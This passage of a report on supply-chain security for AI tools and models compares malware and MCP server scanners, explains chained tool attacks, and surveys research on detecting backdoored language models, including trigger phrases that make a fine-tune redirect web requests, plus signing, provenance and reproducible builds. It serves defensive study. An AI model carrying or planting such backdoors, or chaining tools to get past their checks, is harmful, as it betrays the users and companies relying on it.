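| Scanner | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% |
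| GENIE | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | 44.4% | 0.7% |

The scanners differ so much because malicious and harmless programs use the same functions. A build script and a piece of malware both start other programs, using identical function calls. Packj flags any package that uses a sensitive function, so it catches nearly all the malware but also flags most of the harmless packages. GENIE flags a package only when there is strong evidence that it collects data and sends it away, and misses more than half of the malware. IntelGuard and SocketAI both use the same language model to judge packages. IntelGuard first gives the model similar examples of known malware, which seems to account for its much higher detection rate.

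These rates may not carry over to a company's own packages. The harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which tend to set off more false alarms than average. The malware was mostly unsophisticated, and 80.3% of it used no concealment. The experts who labelled it also used GuardDog to find the code worth examining, which may inflate GuardDog's score. Scanners also become less accurate over time. One trained on older malware caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023.

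Two trials on new PyPI uploads give a better idea of how scanners perform in daily use. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner tuned to flag only 0.1% of harmless packages. Over 37 days it checked 91,949 packages and averaged 2.48 malicious packages and about two false alarms a day. The scanner in *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages. Reviewers confirmed 113 of these as malicious, and most of the other 31 were harmless test uploads. On these figures, one or two in every thousand new packages are malicious, but the true share may be higher because neither trial could count the malware its scanner missed.

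### Scanners for MCP servers

Scanners made for MCP servers have a weaker record. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test of two scanners on 120 specially built malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. Both scanners had limited success. One of them, mcp-scan, has to start a server to examine it, so malicious start-up code would run before the scan finished.

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on 100 real servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated machine. They looked for security flaws in honest servers, so their figures do not show how well a scanner detects malicious ones.

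| Scanner | Flaws reported | Flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP, by Zha and colleagues | 150 | 124 (83%) |
| A language model reading the code without further help | 126 | 64 (51%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard, by Tencent | 191 | 70 (37%) |
| Semgrep, a general code scanner | 141 | 27 (19%) |
| mcp-scanner, by Cisco | 2 | 0 |

Some of the unconfirmed flaws may be real, because the researchers could not always set up the outside services that a server needed. Despite its lead, SCAN-MCP did not report 43 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found.

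False alarms here have much the same cause as on npm. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that an earlier scanner, MCPSafetyScanner, often treated a tool's ordinary access to files or programs as evidence of an attack.

Zha and colleagues also found flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in a row. A server might have one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another that writes files. Each looks reasonable alone, but an attacker can use the second to prepare something that the first will then run. SCAN-MCP reported 20 such chains, and the researchers confirmed 19. When they tried only the last tool of each chain, none of the 19 attacks worked, so a reviewer checking tools one at a time could easily have missed them. Zha and colleagues looked only at tools on the same server, but an agent usually connects to several servers. A clean report on the calculator would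 not cover what the agent might do with the calculator and the payment tool together.

### What a code audit cannot settle

A company that uses a remote server usually cannot see the code that runs there, and even probing it from outside may fail. Of the 640 servers that Padilla confirmed, 414 responded well enough to be tested. Padilla also measured a turnover of 41.6% in three days, so an audit of a remote server can go out of date within a week.

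Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can determine what every program will do, even with all the code available. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever sends a file to a stranger. For any program P, one could write a second program that runs P without network access and then sends a file to a stranger. The second program would send the file only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The same argument works for almost any other question about a program's behaviour.

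This is a serious limit for scanners, which have to accept whatever people upload, but it matters much less to someone reviewing a calculator. The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but many programs are easy to understand. A calculator has no good reason to be complicated, so the reviewer can reject one that is hard to understand.

### Why tests miss a backdoor

Nobody can search a model's weights, as they could a tool's code, for a line that changes the total when a certain supplier's name appears. Testers can instead run the model on many inputs, but a backdoored model will pass every test if none contains the trigger, and the testers don't know what the trigger is.

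Finding a trigger by guessing is impractical. Granite's vocabulary has 100,352 tokens, which can form about 10<sup>15</sup> different three-token phrases. Trying each phrase once would take 32 years at a million tests a second, and a trigger can be longer than three tokens. Rice's proof does not apply here, because a model that accepts inputs of limited length has a finite number of them, but testing them all is possible only in principle.

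The weights that produce the harmful behaviour are in the file whether or not the trigger appears, so several groups have tried to find backdoors there.

### Reading a fine-tune from its weights

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, imagines a team that trusts a base model and orders a fine-tune of it from a supplier. The team writes a short brief stating what the fine-tune should change, and must then judge whether it changes anything else.

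To test this, Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, 1,520 times. Most of the fine-tunes were clean. In the main group of backdoored ones, a secret phrase makes the model write code that sends web requests to the wrong address, ending in `.invalid` instead of `.test`. A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, estimates which tokens the difference affects most, and lists the results in 80 rows on a single page. One row from a backdoored model shows that the change favours "invalid" where the model is about to write "test". The row also shows that none of 22 clean fine-tunes has this effect.

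GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, the brief and six example tasks. It estimates the probability that the fine-tune does something security-relevant that the brief does not cover. Bulut counts any estimate above 50% as a flag.

Bulut also tried a simpler method that runs the models. The base model and the fine-tune both process the six example tasks without any trigger, and a script lists the tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. Astra reads this list instead of the page about the weights.

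| Fine-tunes flagged by Astra | From the weights | From the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Astra did well on full fine-tunes, catching 40 of the 47 backdoors (85%) from the weights and correctly describing the change in all 40. It also relied on the right evidence. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were deleted. When the brief allowed the redirect, it flagged only one. The false alarm rate was 2.2%, and Bulut calculates with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 4.07%.

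Comparing outputs did at least as well, which is surprising because the method never uses the trigger. The poisoned training seems to affect ordinary behaviour slightly. Without the trigger, the model still writes "test", but "invalid" has become a more likely alternative. A tester who looked only at the finished answers would miss this. For full fine-tunes, the gap between 40 and 46 could be chance. For adapters, the gap clearly isn't chance, but the zero occurred because half of the page describes a part of the model that these adapters leave unchanged, so that half was empty. A different page might do better.

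The 85% also applies to one kind of backdoor, the kind Bulut had in mind when designing the page. Astra flagged 14 of 16 redirects to a new destination and 11 of 16 to a lookalike address, but only 6 of 15 fine-tunes that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It flagged two of 16 harmful fine-tunes based on another language model's suggestions. Detection also fell when poisoned examples made up less of the training data, from 15 of 16 at the highest level to 11 of 16 at the lowest.

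The language model may not be essential. A short script that applied a fixed rule to the same pages also caught 40 of the 47, though it raised 26 false alarms to Astra's seven. On a model with a billion weights, less than a third the size of Granite, Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knows it, and a company using it would have to make its own clean fine-tunes for comparison.

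### Choosing between two models, or judging one

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra an easier question. They showed it two small language models with 190 million weights each, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which one. The poisoned model produced gibberish after a trigger word. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run code.

Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the researchers had mixed the poison in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they had added it afterwards. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right 17% of the time, and Goworek and colleagues agree that the second result is not good evidence of skill. The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had trained those two models separately from the start, so their weights differed a great deal. Astra relied on rare tokens that only the poisoned model had learned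 to use. It took these for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

Other tests used pairs of adapters that changed the model's personality. One adapter in each pair was harmless, and the other made the model lie or run a scam. Astra found the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, although the 32 cases used just four different adapters. These adapters misbehaved constantly, so they were not backdoors. When the malicious adapter had a hidden trigger, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one setting and 17 of 32 at another, no better than guessing. It did not find a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tests.

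A company that downloads one checkpoint usually has no clean version to compare it with, which makes a backdoor much harder to detect. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model pairs of fine-tuned models, and it picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of 17.

Bulut also summarises a concurrent study of single models with 8 to 31 billion weights, which are closer to what companies use. The auditors, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could run the models as well as inspect the weights. The researchers planted backdoors in 114 models by editing a few neurons, and Astra flagged 73% of these models and Opus 56%. Among 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged one and Opus two.

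Astra achieved those low false alarm rates without declaring any model clean. It gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models. It also failed to flag about a quarter of the edited ones, so a company that got no verdict would still not know whether to install the model.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor in a model. First, a backdoored model tends to reproduce pieces of the data that poisoned it, sometimes including the trigger. Second, when the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the input, and its output becomes much more predictable. Third, parts of the trigger often activate the backdoor as well as the whole trigger does. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, searches it for suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how well they fit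 these signs.

The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, including some with adapters, and describes it as effective with a low false positive rate. The announcement gives no figures for effectiveness or false positives, so readers cannot compare the scanner with Bulut's results on either measure. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the output varies, as with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

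An outside test casts some doubt on the first sign. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one text related to the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner starts the model off with special tokens from its chat template, so this was not a full trial of it. The trigger was also a style of writing with no fixed wording. Still, the result suggests that memorised text may be a weak clue for some backdoors.

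### Compiled circuits: easy to read, hard to test

The networks in these audits had learned their behaviour from examples, but compiled weights come from explicit rules, which an auditor can sometimes recover. Goworek and colleagues asked Opus and Astra, separately, to turn Astra's Breakout network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Each took only a few minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. The programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks, which someone watching a few games might miss.

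Sah's arithmetic circuit seems to support the opposite conclusion. The circuit contributed exactly zero to the model's output on the 10,534 inputs outside its format, so even Bulut's output comparison, which detects slight changes in probability, would have had almost nothing to find.

The two results are compatible because compiled weights tend to work like switches that are either fully on or fully off. An off switch leaks nothing into the output, so a test reveals nothing unless it includes the input that turns the switch on. But the same design stands out in the weights. Astra's Breakout network has only a few non-zero weights, with values as high as 1,000, while a comparable trained network uses nearly all of its weights and none of them reaches 9. A learned backdoor does leak into ordinary outputs, but its weights are mixed with everything else the model has learned, and none of the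 auditors above managed to turn one back into rules.

Sah's circuit would still be much harder to read than the game network, which is tiny and performs only one task. Granite's circuit has about 1,600 times as many non-zero weights, and the auditor would first have to find them among billions of others. Nobody seems to have reported translating it back into code.

Sah therefore recommends looking for signs of a circuit. The simplest check is to compare the sizes of the model's tables of weights with the official ones. IBM's Granite passes 2,560 numbers per token from one layer to the next, while the version with the circuit passes 3,700, and a short script could find this difference in seconds. An auditor can also look for blocks of weights that have no connection to the rest, unusual numbers of zeros, and extreme or mirrored values. Sah also recommends checking each file's hash against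 the developer's.

Sah did not measure how often these checks miss a circuit or raise a false alarm. The checks also won't find most learned backdoors, since ordinary fine-tuning does not change the sizes of the tables. The checkpoint the invoice company wants would fail them by design, because they can reveal that somebody has added a circuit but not whether it is only a calculator.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

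Rice's theorem limits what code auditors can do, and a similar result applies to models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in two situations.

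In the first case, the bank can only send the model applications and look at its decisions. The proof for this case covers every classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which let people verify who sent a message. Without the key, finding even one application on which the honest and backdoored models disagree would be as hard as forging a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure signatures exist, which most of the internet already relies on.

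In the second situation, the bank can also inspect all the weights and the training data. The result here is much stronger, but it covers only two simple types of model, both of which use randomly chosen features. The firm runs the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one type assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the other assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a faint hidden pattern in random data.

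The theorem means that no test can prove a model clean, so a company that uses a classifier from someone it doesn't trust has to accept some risk. But the theorem does not show that every backdoor is hard to find, and Bulut's were mostly easy to find. The signature result does not protect a backdoor from an auditor who reads the weights. The stronger result does not cover large language models with ordinary training, so it is still an open question whether someone could hide a backdoor that completely in Granite.

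Kaneko (2026) narrows the threat further in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark where the backdoor should act. If training teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training procedure and learn the trigger rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument.

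The proof is of limited use to a company that has never seen its model misbehave, because the company has no examples of the trigger to learn from. The proof is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, as a malicious compiler would.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. The buyer could demand proof that the training followed an agreed procedure, including the choice of random numbers. The buyer could also train the model a little further, but their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. A third option is to add random noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small changes. Noise may work for photographs, but randomly changing a digit on an invoice would change the total.

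### If one update in 1,000 is bad

Bulut's 85% detection rate and 2.2% false alarm rate sound reassuring, but what a flag means also depends on how common backdoors are. Let p be the share of updates that are bad, t the share of bad ones that the audit flags, and f the share of clean ones that it flags. The probability that a flagged update is really bad is

(p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a registry checks 100,000 updates and one in 1,000 is bad, which is about the rate for packages in the first PyPI trial. Nobody knows the rate for models, and it may be far lower. At Bulut's rates, Astra flags 85 of the 100 bad updates and about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones. The table compares Astra with two other checks at the same base rate.

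| Check | Bad ones caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, from the weights | 85 | 2,185 | 3.7% |
| Astra, from the outputs | 98 | 624 | 13.6% |
| IntelGuard, on npm packages | 94 | 1,480 | 6.0% |

A flag from the weight audit would therefore be wrong about 26 times out of 27. Passing the audit is more informative, because it lowers the chance that an update is bad from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,600, provided the backdoor is of the kind that Bulut tested.

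The code scanner's flags would usually be wrong too, but a person can read the flagged lines and often tell whether the code is malicious, as MalGuard's reviewers did with their 144 packages. Astra also explains each flag, and the reviewer can check that explanation against the page of evidence. But neither the page nor Astra gives the trigger, so the reviewer cannot easily confirm the suspicion by making the model misbehave.

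An easy follow-up is to run the output comparison on every update that Astra flagged from the weights. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, an update that failed both would have about an 86% chance of being bad. Bulut did not test this, and the real figure is probably lower because the same language model reads both pages.

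## Attesting where a tool or a model came from

No audit can prove that the checkpoint is harmless, so the company may also want to know whether it came from someone trustworthy and whether anyone has altered it since. Semgrep argues that models need provenance standards for this reason. Packages arguably need such standards less, but so far they have much more provenance evidence than models do.

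### How a package gets its evidence

The simplest evidence is a hash, like the one PyPI publishes for the calculator package. The user's software calculates the hash of the whole downloaded file and compares it with the published hash. With a modern hash function, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash, so a match means the downloaded file is identical to the published one.

The user still needs a trustworthy source for the hash. If the company takes it from PyPI along with the calculator, an attacker who controls PyPI can replace both. A lockfile, a saved list of exact versions and hashes, prevents this for later installations. But as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, a lockfile only shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody locked it, not that it was the right file to begin with.

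A signature also identifies who signed the file. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. A program uses the private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. Someone who alters the file can't produce a new valid signature without the private key. In practice, users often can't find the public key or tell whose it is. PyPI (2024) reviewed the signatures that authors had uploaded over the years and found many impossible to verify. It had already stopped accepting signatures of this kind in 2023.

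Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids the need for authors to look after keys. A release on npm or PyPI can now work like this:

1. The author keeps the source code in a repository on GitHub. A workflow, which is a script that GitHub runs on its own machines, builds the package.
2. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that identifies the repository, the workflow file, the branch and the commit (the exact version of the source code).
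3. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public key and the token. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate that links the key to that workflow for about ten minutes.
4. The workflow writes a statement that includes the package's hash, signs it, and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where anyone can look for signatures that shouldn't exist.
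6. The user's software hashes the download, compares the result with the statement, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It must also check that the certificate names the repository the user expected.

The signed statement is an attestation. The example in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) gives the package's name, version and hash, and the accompanying data link the package to its source code and build instructions. PyPI's usual statement covers less. It records which workflow uploaded the file but does not describe the build, as Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, the npm website shows an error if the author later deletes the source repository or makes it private.

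The reliability of a build statement depends on who wrote it and how well they protected the build. SLSA, a widely used security standard, grades this in three levels in *Build*.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement of who built the package, how, and from what | Mistakes only, because the statement is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service that writes and signs the statement | Changes after the build |
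| 3 | A service that also isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Changes during the build |

All this helps only if somebody checks it. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, simulated a compromised registry that put malicious code into real packages, and tried to install them with 25 package managers. Only Go's verified signatures by default. npm can do so with extra configuration, while pip, Python's standard installer, lacked complete verification. Hashes work better. If the project has a lockfile, npm detects an altered package, but pip still needs extra steps. The setup instructions for the calculator package don't give a version number, so a company that simply followed them would probably check neither signatures nor hashes.

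### Valid signatures on malicious releases

In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, which makes network-monitoring software, installed signed updates that contained a backdoor. Attackers had broken into the system that built the company's product, Orion. When a build started, their malware replaced one source file with a malicious version, then put the original back after the build. SolarWinds signed the result as usual. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

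A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because SolarWinds had released that file and nobody had altered it since. A signature doesn't show what the file does. SLSA's third level is meant to prevent this kind of tampering during a build.

An attack on Red Hat in June 2026 shows why even that isn't enough. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces it to a GitHub account compromised by malware in a code-editor extension. The attacker published malicious versions of 32 npm packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) counts 96 such versions, all with valid provenance. Red Hat found that none of its released products included them.

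BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how the packages passed the checks. npm accepted uploads from any workflow with the right repository and file name, whatever branch it ran on. The attacker used temporary branches, and the nine that BoostSecurity recovered each existed for at most 73 seconds. The project's protected main branch never changed. The attestations accurately recorded the strange branch names, but the publishing process didn't check them. A user who accepted only packages built from a release branch would have rejected these.

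The SolarWinds attackers changed the build, while the source code was clean. At Red Hat, GitHub correctly built malicious source code, so a more secure build service would not have helped. Version 1.2 of SLSA has added a separate set of levels for source code.

Missing provenance can also be a warning. An attacker who steals a password may upload a new version of a package by hand, without the provenance that earlier versions had. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses such versions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that the rule blocked 1.6% of 1,000 popular packages and 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones. Among the popular packages, 14 of the 16 failures came from one legitimate security fix that its maintainers had published by hand.

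The rule also misses most attacks. It can only flag a malicious version that has less evidence than earlier versions, and only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's census had any earlier evidence. In a separate set of reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to get 15 of them through by adding the missing evidence. So the rule mainly stops careless attackers. A company that uses it will also sometimes have to make exceptions for legitimate updates.

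### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, and someone could replace the tokenizer or the chat template without touching the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing the files together. The signing program hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry also includes the file's path. The program then signs the manifest and saves the signature separately, so the model stays unchanged. To verify the model, the user's program hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest.

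The signer can use Sigstore, a company certificate or a plain key pair. This flexibility makes the format easy to adopt, but a signature alone can prove very little. The stranger who published the modified Granite checkpoint could sign it too, and the valid signature would show only that this stranger had released these files.

IBM began signing its Granite models with version 4.0, in October 2025. The signature no longer matches once somebody adds Sah's circuit to the weights, even if the circuit is exactly as described. If the circuit is kept separate, the company could still check IBM's files against IBM's signature.

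Lower-precision copies cause the same problem. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), people who run models on their own machines typically use a converted copy, and they can't use a signature on the original weights to decide which copy to accept. Whoever made the conversion would have to sign the result. Even then, the user would know only who converted the model, unless someone else could repeat the conversion and get the same file.

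### How much evidence exists

Packages are well ahead of models in attesting origin, though by how much depends on which packages one counts. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the latest release of packages on four registries. PyPI (2025) counted uploads over a year, and Santos-Grueiro counted packages that update regularly. For models, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted how many of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face had labels naming the base model or the training data.

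| Source | What it counted | Evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues | Packages on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems | Attestation for the latest release | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
| PyPI | Uploads to PyPI in 2025 | Attestation | 17% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Regularly updated PyPI packages | Attestation for at least one release | 40% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Regularly updated npm packages | Attestation for at least one release | 43% |
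| *Permissive-Washing* | Hugging Face models | Unsigned label naming a base model | 29.6% |
| *Permissive-Washing* | Hugging Face models | Unsigned label naming training data | 7.1% |

The package figures differ because registries hold many packages that nobody has updated for years. Santos-Grueiro's samples also include more automated publishers than usual, and automation makes attestations easy. For a calculator that its author still maintains, the chance of finding an attestation is probably between the lowest and highest figures.

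The Hugging Face labels are much weaker evidence, since the uploader can type in anything. The 29.6% figure is less bad than it looks, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to list. But nearly every model has training data, and only 7.1% of the models list any.

Nobody seems to have counted the signed models on Hugging Face. Signing is further along on some other sites. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes adding the same signing format to NGC and to Google's Kaggle. These signatures would not help a company that wants a small developer's fine-tune or an adapter from Hugging Face.

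### What a model's record should contain

A bill of materials lists a product's parts, which for ordinary software means the libraries and their versions. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now also have fields for models and datasets. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that both formats can describe a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. A publisher could sign the whole document, but the signature would show only who made the claims.

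For a fine-tune, a useful record would include:

- the hash of the exact base model
- the hashes of all the training data, and the order in which the model saw them
- the version of the training program and its libraries
- the settings, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps and the random seed
- the type of hardware, which can slightly change the results

If somebody merged several adapters, the record would also need the hash of each one and the proportions of the mix.

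A compiled circuit needs a much shorter list, because compiling uses no training data. Sah's compiler starts from the base model's weights and information about how the model splits text. It can also use measurements of the typical signal strength between the model's layers, which come to at most 81 numbers for Granite's 40 layers. The record would also need the compiler's version, the number of digits the circuit handles, and the precision of the weights. The whole record would fit on one page, and someone else could use it to compile the circuit again and check the publisher's claims.

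An adapter from Program-as-Weights falls between a tool and a model. Its provenance record should contain the user's description and the hashes of both compiler models. A complete record would also have to cover those models' training data.

Current standards leave room for much of this without requiring it. SLSA's first level requires a record of the builder, the process and the main inputs, which could in principle describe a training run. The OpenSSF format has an optional section for extra information, and Maruseac and colleagues say they are working on adding training data sources and hardware. They are working with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose guide *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents model signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of this kind.

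Legal requirements are broader but less exact. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their training and publish a summary of the data, although many open models are exempt from the documentation rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally counts as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An ordinary fine-tune would take far less, and adding Sah's circuit involves no training. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a bill of materials for commercial software from December 2027, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies. Neither law would give the invoice company a signed record of how a stranger modified Granite.

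### Local files and hosted services

With a downloaded checkpoint, the company can record one hash, or one manifest if there are several files, that covers both the language model and the arithmetic circuit. With the calculator package, it needs hashes for Granite, the package and every library. The checkpoint's advantage is small, because a lockfile can record the extra hashes automatically. But any update to the circuit changes the checkpoint's hash, and the company would then have to compare the weights to find out whether the rest of the model had stayed the same.

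A remote tool can change after the company has approved it. The company can save a hash of the tool's description and ask for approval again if the description changes, and some MCP scanners do this. But the tool's operator can replace the code behind it without changing the description.

A hosted model can change in the same way, sometimes by accident. For several weeks in August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour. The faults were in the systems that ran the model, so a hash of its weights would not have revealed them.

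If the model's weights are public, a customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's. Language models choose words partly at random, so even identical models can give different answers, and the customer has to compare many. Researchers at Stanford University developed a statistical test for this in 2024. With about ten answers per question, it typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. They tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's own weights. The providers may have been using lower-precision copies. Like other tests of a model's answers, this one would probably miss a backdoor.

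In 2025, the company Prime Intellect published a more exact check called TOPLOC. As the model generates text, the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the numbers it computes internally, and a customer with the same weights can recalculate those numbers to check the fingerprint. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the request or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the provider has to cooperate, and the customer needs a copy of the weights and a machine that can run them. According to Sharif's draft, no production system signs individual answers in a way that links them to a particular model and its training data.

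A customer can use hardware attestation without having the weights. The processor contains a private key from its manufacturer and runs the model in a protected area of memory. The chip hashes the software when it starts, and the software can hash the weights as it loads them. The customer sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report. The customer can check the signature with the manufacturer and compare the hashes with the expected values.

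This makes the model only slightly slower. Phala, which sells such services, measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found it was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest models. The attestation report is useful only if the customer knows which hashes to expect, so the provider has to publish its software or let an independent auditor inspect it.

The protection is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read secret keys as they passed between the processor and its memory. With those keys they could forge attestations, including ones that appeared to show a model running on a protected Nvidia chip. Hardware attestation therefore protects better against hackers who break into a provider remotely than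 against a dishonest provider.

The strictest option is a cryptographic proof that the provider ran a particular model correctly. It needs no special chip and keeps the weights secret. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. Newer systems may be faster, but for an invoice total, adding the three amounts again would be a better check, because the proof would show only that the agreed model produced the total, which could still be wrong.

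## Reproducing a tool build and a set of weights

A signed provenance record can identify the source code behind a file, but the user still has to trust the builder who wrote the record. With a reproducible build, someone else can rebuild the file from the same source with the same tools and compare the two files bit for bit. A match shows that the published file comes from the published source, though the source may still be malicious.

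An independent build would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a clean machine would have produced a different program. But Orion's source code was secret, so only SolarWinds could have made the comparison. At Red Hat, a rebuild would have produced the same program, because the attacker had put the malicious code into the source.

### Rebuilding packages

Two untampered builds of the same source often differ because a build may record the time or the folder it ran in, or store files in the order the disk returned them. Developers have to remove these differences before a bit-for-bit comparison is useful.

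The calculator package is an easy case because it consists of readable Python code. If its author has a public repository, the company can unpack the file from PyPI and compare its code directly with the repository's, even if the dates differ. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that PyPI has no defined method for reproducible builds, and thinks one could work without any effort from package authors. Such a method would have to record the software used in each build. Even if nobody repeated the build, users could check that record for tools that attackers are known to have compromised.

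Debian, a widely used version of Linux, is much further along. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, runs a server that monitors Debian's official packages and tries to rebuild them. In May 2026 Debian's release team announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages", as Reproducible Builds reported that month. Sibaud (2026), in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*, reports that a package must now be reproducible to enter or stay in the testing version, which will become Debian 14.

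Sibaud reports that, among Debian packages that work on any type of processor, 23,371 passed and 414 failed, a success rate of about 98.3%. A pure Python calculator would belong to this group. Packages with machine code for a particular processor are generally harder to reproduce, so the rate for Debian as a whole is probably lower.

### What counts as the source

The 2024 attack on xz Utils shows how a backdoor can go undetected in a reproducible build. xz Utils is a set of compression programs that nearly every Linux system includes. In February and March, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan, who had contributed to the project for more than two years, released two versions containing a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands through the SSH login service.

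The public repository contained the harmful code disguised as test data, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive, the package of source files that Linux distributions download. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases.

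Rebuilding Debian's package from the same archive would have produced the same backdoored file. Building from the repository would have produced a clean one, and the mismatch would have been a warning. However, such archives normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script did not look suspicious.

The invoice company could make the same mistake. PyPI often offers a source archive next to the installable file, but the same person uploads both. The company should compare the installable file with the repository, where other people are more likely to have seen the code.

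### Trusting the compiler

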